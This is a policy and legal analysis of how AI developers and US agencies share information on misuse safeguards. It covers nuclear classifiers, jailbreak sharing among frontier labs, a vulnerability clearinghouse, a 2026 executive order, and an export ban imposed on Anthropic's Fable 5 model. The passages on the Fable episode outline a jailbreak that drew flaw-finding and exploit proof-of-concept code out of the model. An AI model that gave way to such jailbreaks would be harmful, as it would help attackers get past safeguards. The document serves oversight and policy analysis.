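Weapons scientists at the NNSA may know that one of Claude's answers is dangerous, and Anthropic's staff may know which users keep asking for it. Laws and business interests limit how much either group can tell the other. Each kind of information has its own obstacle, and each workaround loses something:

| Holder | Information | Main obstacle | Workaround | What it loses |
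|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Risk indicators | Classification | A list written at a level the developer may see | The reasons behind the items |
| Agency | Test prompts | Classification | Synthetic prompts | Realism |
| Agency | Threat reports | Danger to intelligence sources | A version without the source | Any way to judge reliability |
| Agency | Test results | Classification | A summary | Details needed for a repair |
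| Developer | Access to models | Trade secrets, fear of theft | Contracts that limit use | Some control over the model |
| Developer | Capability findings | Trade secrets, fear of regulators | Private briefings | Public scrutiny |
| Developer | Misuse reports | Privacy, uncertain suspicions | Reports without names | Leads for investigators |
| Developer | User data | Privacy law | Court orders, emergency disclosure | Early warning |

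### Information that is born secret

Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official decides that releasing it would damage national security, and officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. No official has to act first, and it does not matter who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". A student such as Phillips can therefore produce a secret from public sources.

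The courts have hardly tested the rule against private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the lawsuit after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the case. It is just as unclear how the rule applies to AI. If a model worked out a design secret from public physics, the Act's definition would seem to cover the answer, and the company would have Restricted Data in its logs, perhaps without knowing it.

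The rule also limits what an expert may say about an answer. Under Energy Department regulations, people with access to Restricted Data are not to confirm or deny the accuracy of classified weapons information that has become public, because confirming a rumour shows that it is true. Similarly, an NNSA scientist who tells an uncleared engineer that a model's answer is right could give away a secret, even though the engineer has already read the answer.

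Access to Restricted Data requires a clearance normally open only to American citizens, but AI companies recruit worldwide, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. American export rules can treat showing even unclassified technical information to a foreign colleague as an export. A company might therefore lawfully hold a list of indicators that some of the people who build its classifiers are not allowed to see.

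### What the workarounds lose

The NNSA got around the problem by writing its indicators at a level it could share, but a developer will find the list hard to extend without knowing the reasons behind it. Similarly, if a pharmacy tells its assistants to report bulk purchases of a certain cold medicine, but not that criminals extract a drug ingredient from it, the assistants will miss a customer who switches to another brand with the same ingredient.

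If a company hires people with security clearances, they can discuss the classified reasons for the NNSA's advice with the agency. But they cannot repeat those reasons to the uncleared colleagues who write the code, or copy classified examples onto the company's ordinary computers. People can sometimes recover training data from a model, so a classifier trained on such examples might itself have to be classified, in which case the company could not run it on public conversations.

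An agency can also test the model inside a classified system, as CAISI's agreements allow. This protects the agency's questions, which the developer's staff could read if the developer hosted the model, but it puts trade secrets at risk because government staff then have a copy of the weights. The White House order therefore makes access to covered models subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

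Such rules depend on the agencies' own security. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. In November 2026 an intruder got into some of the Treasury financial-crimes unit's systems, and the CIA and FBI also had recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

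A classified test may also leave out some of the safeguards. Anthropic reviews accounts and rechecks flagged conversations on its own systems, so a copy of Claude on an isolated government computer would probably lack both safeguards. The results would be a better guide to the model than to the service people use.

The developer may receive only a summary of an agency's test results. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Suppose the agency asks 200 questions on ten topics and gets ten dangerous answers. If all ten are on one topic, the developer needs a narrow repair, but if there is one on each topic, something is wrong with the whole safeguard. The failure rate is 5% in both cases, so it doesn't show the developer which problem it has. Naming the topic would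 help, but the name might be sensitive. The NNSA could instead write new, shareable prompts similar to those that drew dangerous answers, much as it supplied sample prompts for the classifier.

Researchers sometimes avoid secrecy by changing the question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes workshops that the industry body held in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. Experts there said that progress was difficult without access to highly classified information, so the workshops left out weapon design, the subject of the NNSA's indicators, and considered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants. This made discussion possible, but secrecy was still an obstacle because much of the information about how plants defend themselves is sensitive or classified.

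The Forum considers access to nuclear material, rather than knowledge, the main obstacle for a malicious actor, which weakens the case for putting great weight on those indicators. If the Forum is right, better guards and locks may prevent more harm than a better classifier. However, it was assessing risks to civilian nuclear security, and a state that already has the material might still lack the knowledge.

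Intelligence about threats is hard to share because a report can reveal who supplied it. Agencies often write a second version that omits the source, but then a developer cannot judge how reliable the warning is. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include sharing information. A warning that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular company's weights would be useful even without the source, because tightening security would do the company little harm if the warning proved wrong.

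### What system cards disclose

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests, contain little about nuclear weapons. When the NNSA's first tests of Claude became public in 2024, Anthropic withheld the findings but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and others. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, the company ran no nuclear evaluations itself, relied on the NNSA, and did not publish the results.

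In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data when testing its models for nuclear risks, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the Energy Department.

Anthropic's more recent cards give nuclear risks less prominence. Its February 2026 card had a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations, with a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. The equivalent chapter in the Claude Opus 4.8 card covered only chemical and biological risks. The September card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and has no nuclear section. The NNSA may still be testing every model, but the cards no longer have a regular section where readers could find out.

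The same card reports its biology tests in detail. Some of the difference is justified, because nuclear results are more dangerous to publish. But a company can keep results secret and still disclose whether a test took place. Anthropic's August Risk Report handles secrecy better, because the company published it with redactions, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public therefore relies largely on what each company chooses to publish.

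### Sharing among developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so developers also have reason to warn each other. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have done so under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information:

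- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

A company that receives information may use it only for listed purposes, such as improving a safeguard or designing a safety test. The agreement needs these limits because its members are competitors. Antitrust law restricts what they may agree to do together, and a detailed description of a model's weakness may reveal something about how its developer built it.

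Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used this information-sharing arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Some of its tools are too sensitive to publish. Neither account mentions Anthropic's nuclear classifier, although the company promised to share its approach. Anthropic could explain its method to the other members, but they would presumably need the NNSA's permission to see the indicators.

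xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not among the six companies in the arrangement, and a developer outside the group may hear of a jailbreak later than its competitors do. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers and to explore sharing information with governments.

It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting duties, so it would keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. This is sensible up to a point, but the Forum represents the companies that would benefit. If regulators could never act on anything a company had volunteered, the company could protect itself by volunteering its worst failures. A better rule would protect the act of sharing but let officials use the same facts if they learned them another way.

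### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Software flaws are easier to share than weapon secrets, because they stop being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. The Treasury's clearinghouse for such flaws, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after the June order's deadline. The White House would not name the companies taking part, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

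Companies and researchers can report flaws, including those that AI models find. Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then open a case in VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where analysts can work with the makers of the flawed software on a fix. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements private arrangements and does not replace them.

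A month after the launch, outside experts were doubtful. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the institute's coordination centre did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also said a central store of unrepaired flaws would let attackers "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The November breach of the Treasury's own financial-crimes unit raises doubts about its ability to protect such a store. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury also did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

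Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and preferred that it restaff CISA. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to software makers, but thought the government could usefully tell people what to do about them. Officials know which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so they could advise developers on which flaws to repair first. Like the NNSA's list, such a ranking would let the government share its conclusions without revealing its reasons.

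Companies also have legal worries. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity lawyer warned in July that disclosing a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior White House official said at the launch that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

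Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would keep the law in force through 2035. If it lapses, companies could still report flaws, but their lawyers would have more reason to object.

Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline now, so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse had helped. One measure would be the time between discovering a flaw and repairing it. Officials could publish the average without identifying any unrepaired flaw.

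### When a developer reports a user

American law does not generally require a developer to tell the government about a user who seeks help with a weapon, and may even forbid it. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, companies that carry or store the public's communications usually may not volunteer the contents to the government. They may do so if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. Otherwise, investigators generally need a warrant for the contents, and a subpoena or court order for records such as a user's name. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, and their orders often forbid the company to tell the user.

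Whether the 1986 act covers a conversation with a chatbot is unsettled, since Congress was thinking mainly of messages between people. Where the act doesn't apply, a company's own privacy policy may be the main limit on what it can tell the government. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

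That standard works for someone who announces an attack. It works poorly in cases where nobody is in immediate danger, like the grant application for virus research that Claude refused to draft. Anthropic left the names out of its account, so it warned others about the method but gave an intelligence service little to investigate.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of a cyberattack despite other laws, as long as they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It does not give them similar freedom to report someone who asks suspicious questions about a pathogen, though such a person may be more dangerous than most hackers.

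Congress could extend the same permission to biological and nuclear threats, but removing personal information would leave much less to share. The technical signs of a cyberattack are usually things like internet addresses or malicious code, while the evidence about a suspected weapon maker is their conversation with the AI.

Government involvement in a classifier also raises a legal question, because American courts can treat a private company's search as the government's own, subject to constitutional limits, if officials directed or encouraged it. Anthropic has a good argument that its nuclear classifier is not a government search, because it chose to run the classifier and uses it to enforce its own rules. But if Congress required every developer to scan conversations for the NNSA's indicators and report the matches, a defendant could argue that the government had searched millions of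 people without a warrant.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. For secret intelligence orders, the law lets companies report only broad ranges, such as 0 to 249. Counts of requests need not include tips that companies volunteer, so the public cannot tell how often developers report suspected weapon makers. A yearly total of these tips, broken down by type of threat and receiving agency, would fill much of that gap without identifying anyone.

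### Can outsiders trust secret reasons?

Cryptographers hold that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Outsiders can then study the method without having to trust its maker. A developer could partly follow this principle with a nuclear classifier by publishing how it trained the classifier, what share of conversations it checks and what happens after a flag, and keeping only the indicators secret. But a list of indicators, unlike a cipher's random key, can be good or bad, and only someone who has seen it can tell which.

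Outsiders can sometimes check for false alarms without the list. Anyone can ask a model harmless questions and see which ones it refuses. Users discovered this way that Fable 5's biology blocks were too broad. This does not work if a classifier only flags conversations for the company's staff. Finding the dangerous questions that a safeguard misses is harder, because the tester has to know which questions are dangerous. For nuclear weapons, the NNSA is the obvious tester, but it also helped to build the safeguard.

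Publishing even good test results can be risky. If Anthropic announced for each new model that the NNSA had found nothing worrying, leaving out the announcement for one model would reveal that the agency had found a problem. The safest facts to publish are therefore those that don't depend on what the test found, such as the date, the version of the model, whether the safeguards were on, and roughly how many questions the testers asked.

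A company could also state that, before release, it had made every change the agency asked for. The statement would be true whether the agency had asked for ten changes or none, so it would not reveal what the testing had found. A company that had not made the changes would have to delay the release or release the model without the statement, and either would put pressure on it to finish the work. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's judgement about which changes were necessary, but they would know that someone qualified had tested the model.

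## Is cooperation voluntary? Agreements, the 2026 order and the June 2026 export ban

No American law requires an AI developer to let a security agency test its models before release, and the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not change that. Ten days later his administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. A developer that gets a request from an agency now has to consider how the government might respond to a refusal, and whether a court would step in.

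### The testing agreements

Developers' agreements with CAISI come closest to being voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 it added agreements with three more developers.

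A developer can use the testers' findings to improve its model. NIST calls these improvements voluntary, and it announced no power to delay a release. CAISI's record of evaluations suggests that companies are willing to take part on these terms.

A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI is also dealing with other parts of government. The members of CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce have included the NSA, the Energy Department and the national laboratories since the group began in November 2024. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could alter or bury the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre money and attention. Test results that a company shares with a standards body may now reach people who can act against the company.

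### What the June order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 deals with frontier models. The version on the White House website sets out the following steps:

- Under 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking ability, and a threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
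- The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
- Under 3(b)(i), a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- Under 3(b)(ii), it may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.
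- Under 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so a developer that follows every step will wait more than a month before selling it to the public. The wording is also somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. Read literally, the "determination" in 3(a) is about where the threshold lies, but two law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Ropes & Gray, like most commentators, take it to cover individual models as well.

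The promise in 3(c) only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves all their other powers. Wilson Sonsini points out that the promise does not cover export controls, and that a model with the NSA's label is "a strong candidate" for them. The label could therefore lead to a penalty under another law, even though the order attaches none. The firm also notes that the president can demand information from companies, as President Biden did from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production.

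Section 5 also provides that the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court. If the government kept a model for 45 days or let the wrong people use it, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law. The government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered.

Ropes & Gray expects the scheme to become less voluntary over time even if its text stays the same. When most of an industry joins a voluntary programme, customers and officials start to treat it as the standard of care, and a company that stays out has to explain why. Foreign developers have an obvious reason to stay out, since taking part means giving an unreleased product to an American intelligence agency.

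### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The order required only the benchmark to be classified. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

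That remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The filing also includes what journalists learned from people at the briefings. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if their advanced capabilities could threaten national security. It apparently does not define these terms clearly. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the government logs access to it, and the company's own employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model.

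The restriction on employees makes taking part a greater burden than the order suggests, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research. The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds, because a company can switch off a closed model if someone finds a problem but cannot recall weights already downloaded. A developer could also avoid the review by publishing its weights.

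Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement on producing records, but at the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

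Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, but OpenAI chose to. According to CBS News, Altman said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms outside the briefing would stay away because they knew too little about the terms. Those firms can refuse to take part, but they can hardly give informed consent without having read the rules.

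### How the order came about

The government's interest in reviewing models grew out of Anthropic's own decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Anthropic says it began working with officials on what became the June order at about the same time.

Trump cancelled a first signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that infighting among officials over how much to make compulsory delayed the order for weeks. The signed version resembles what Anthropic had already done, which was to give trusted partners access before the public.

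### The 12 June letter

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted partners could use it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

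Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. Accounts of how this reached the government differ. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern about Chinese access to Mythos alarmed the administration. The podcast ChinaTalk placed the call on Thursday 11 June. David Sacks credited a "highly credible trusted partner" without naming it. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the report came from Amazon's researchers, but wrote only that the government "became aware" of it.

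At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

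Sacks gave the administration's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarised three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

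Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on how dangerous the jailbreak was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admitted that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out on 12 June. But it reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show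 a flaw is real. Security teams write these routinely, though an attacker can build on them. The government has not published its own evidence.

Sacks has more support for his claim that the government asked before it ordered. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic mentioned no such request in either statement. If Politico and ChinaTalk are both right, the government moved from a phone call to a request to a legal order in little more than a day.

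A government needs some way to act quickly when a company won't fix a dangerous product, and tests before a launch can miss dangers that are discovered later. This is a reasonable defence of the government's action, but it depends on the danger being real, and officials did not show the company their evidence in writing before acting.

### Whether Commerce had the power

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such letters fairly often to stop makers of chips and chip equipment from selling to particular Chinese customers. The letter to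 Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, which would include Canadian civilians. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

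A more basic problem is that the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, applies only if the exporter releases the technology itself. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover it.

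The government has two possible replies. One is that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard essay responds that the rules do not treat giving someone in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from a program to its source code. The other, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers, such as instructions for building hacking tools, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify keeping those answers from foreigners, but it would justify keeping the whole model from them only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the answers, which was the point in dispute.

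Rozenshtein still finds the legal theory plausible on its face, and thinks the case for control is strongest for the model weights. But controlling the weights would affect only foreign staff with access to them, and the company might need some of those staff to repair the safeguards.

No court settled the question. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than suing, but one of its customers did sue. Legion, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, filed its complaint on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026) and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the judge to cancel.

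### How the ban ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

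In between, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier fixes a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, but it also flags more of Fable users' harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

The company also made four commitments:

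- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
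- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals but doesn't separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much the ban changed what Anthropic agreed to do. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway, but it made the offer while its best products were unavailable.

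The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objects that the two sides settled privately and published no standard for imposing or lifting such a ban. It expects companies to be less open about weaknesses if openness can lead to a recall. That may be the most damaging consequence for misuse safeguards, because Amazon's researchers did what a good red team should do, and the next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's model may hesitate to tell the government.

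Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks, 2026) criticizes the government on different grounds, arguing that it has only blunt tools and no proportionate remedies. It could, for instance, have given Anthropic a week to block the technique while Fable stayed online.

Choosing a proportionate remedy requires a measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own case look mild, but if a government had agreed to such a scale in advance,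 it would have had to say where it disagreed.

### The GPT-5.6 request

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

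OpenAI agreed. Altman told employees in a memo, which The Information reported, that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had spoken to him the day before. According to a source familiar with the matter, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Section 3(c) of the order does not require approval before release, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

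The OpenAI case also counts against the simplest explanation of the Anthropic ban, that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. OpenAI was not in a public fight with the government, yet its model faced restrictions too, and Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The government gave Anthropic a legal order but only made a request of OpenAI, which might reflect a grudge. It might also reflect timing, because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the ban and had not yet launched anything they could order it to withdraw.

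### The Pentagon's label

Suspicions of a grudge come from the dispute over military use of Claude, in which the government did much more than cancel a contract. In addition to the supply chain label and the federal ban, Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, including non-military business, on 27 February and 3 March 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

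Anthropic sued on 9 March (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon's own designation survived on appeal, so the win was incomplete.

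The Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with misuse safeguards, but people involved in it spoke about the export ban as if the two were connected. Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Whether or not the dispute influenced the ban, a developer deciding how to answer a safety request can therefore reasonably worry about its other quarrels with the government.

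### Models rejected or pulled back

VandeHei reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several models. He may have meant few or no cases beyond Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which the public knew about in June. But he also compared the NSA's vetting to "a secret regulatory regime", which suggests there were further cases.

VandeHei does not explain what rejection means. The NSA might have told a developer that its safeguards were too weak and received an improved version a week later, which would be ordinary testing, firmly worded. Or it might have permanently blocked a product, which would be licensing. He does not report whether the companies could have refused. It is also unclear whether they could have refused the NSA's later request to pause their cryptography research.

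### What a refusal costs

The available cases differ a good deal in what the government could do to a company that said no:

| Request or order | Legal duty to comply | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | None | None known |
| Early access under the June order | None | None in the order |
| Request to withdraw Fable 5 | None | An export order, on Sacks's account |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | Unknown, because OpenAI agreed |
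| Export-control letter | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation |
| Pentagon's demand for wider use of Claude | None | Loss of government business and a ban on dealings with contractors |

The evidence suggests that companies can still decline to share a model for testing, but that refusing to withhold a powerful model is much riskier. This distinction may not last, because officials are unlikely to trust the safeguards of a model they have not seen. A company that refuses testing therefore makes a later order to withhold the model more likely.

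Lutnick's Commerce Department includes both CAISI, which NIST describes as the industry's main point of contact for testing, and the bureau that sent the export letter. One part of the department therefore asks companies to expose their models' weaknesses, while another can take those models off the market. Nobody has shown that CAISI's results led to the ban, and CAISI's finding that the safeguards were strong may have helped to end it. But no published rule bars using voluntary test results as grounds for an export order.

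Suppose a developer loses $10 million for every day it holds back a new model, and $30 million for every day the government shuts down a model that customers already rely on. A 30-day review would cost it $300 million and an 18-day shutdown $540 million. Purely as insurance, the review would be worth joining only if it cut the chance of a shutdown by at least 56 percentage points. A 90-day shutdown would cost $2.7 billion, so a cut of just over 11 points would be enough. These invented figures show that a company's willingness to volunteer depends heavily on how long it fears a ban would last, which Anthropic did not know about its own ban on 12 June.

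Fable 5 is also a discouraging example of how much protection a developer gets by joining. Government testers had attacked the model's safeguards before launch, but the company still lost the model three days after releasing it. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, says the government "reviewed and cleared" the model before disabling it. "Cleared" overstates the case, since the government had no procedure for clearing models.

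Pressure can also come from investors. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and that the possibility that the government would switch off its models threatened those plans. A company in that position has reason to settle quickly even if it expects to win in court.

### Where a company could appeal

The June order offers no appeal, and nobody outside the briefings knows whether the framework does. A company that receives an export letter can go to court, but only on narrow grounds. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Companies can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Doubts about whether using a model is an export would matter in such a case, because they concern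 the department's powers.

To defend the supply chain designation in the Pentagon case, the government had to submit a record of its reasons, and the judge could see how little was in it. Nobody has forced it to do the same for the export ban. But the Pentagon judgment came six months after the first designation, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. An injunction, which Legion planned to request, can suspend an order much sooner, although judges are often reluctant to grant one when the government invokes national security.

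Public protest is faster. During the ban, Alex Stamos organised an open letter against it, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the letter shortened the ban, but it gave officials a reason to explain themselves that Anthropic's private objections did not. A small developer would find it much harder to attract such support.

People also need to know about a decision before they can protest it. Fable 5 had a huge number of users when it went offline, and one of them went to court. If the NSA turns down an unreleased model, there are no customers who could sue, and if the company keeps quiet, nobody else knows about the decision.

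## Who checks that the safeguards work

Most of what the public knows about misuse safeguards comes from the companies that run them. An audit replaces the company's word with an independent check, against stated criteria, that a safeguard exists and works as claimed. Asking whether a safeguard works involves five separate questions:

1. Is the threat model right, so that the developer is looking for the dangers that matter?
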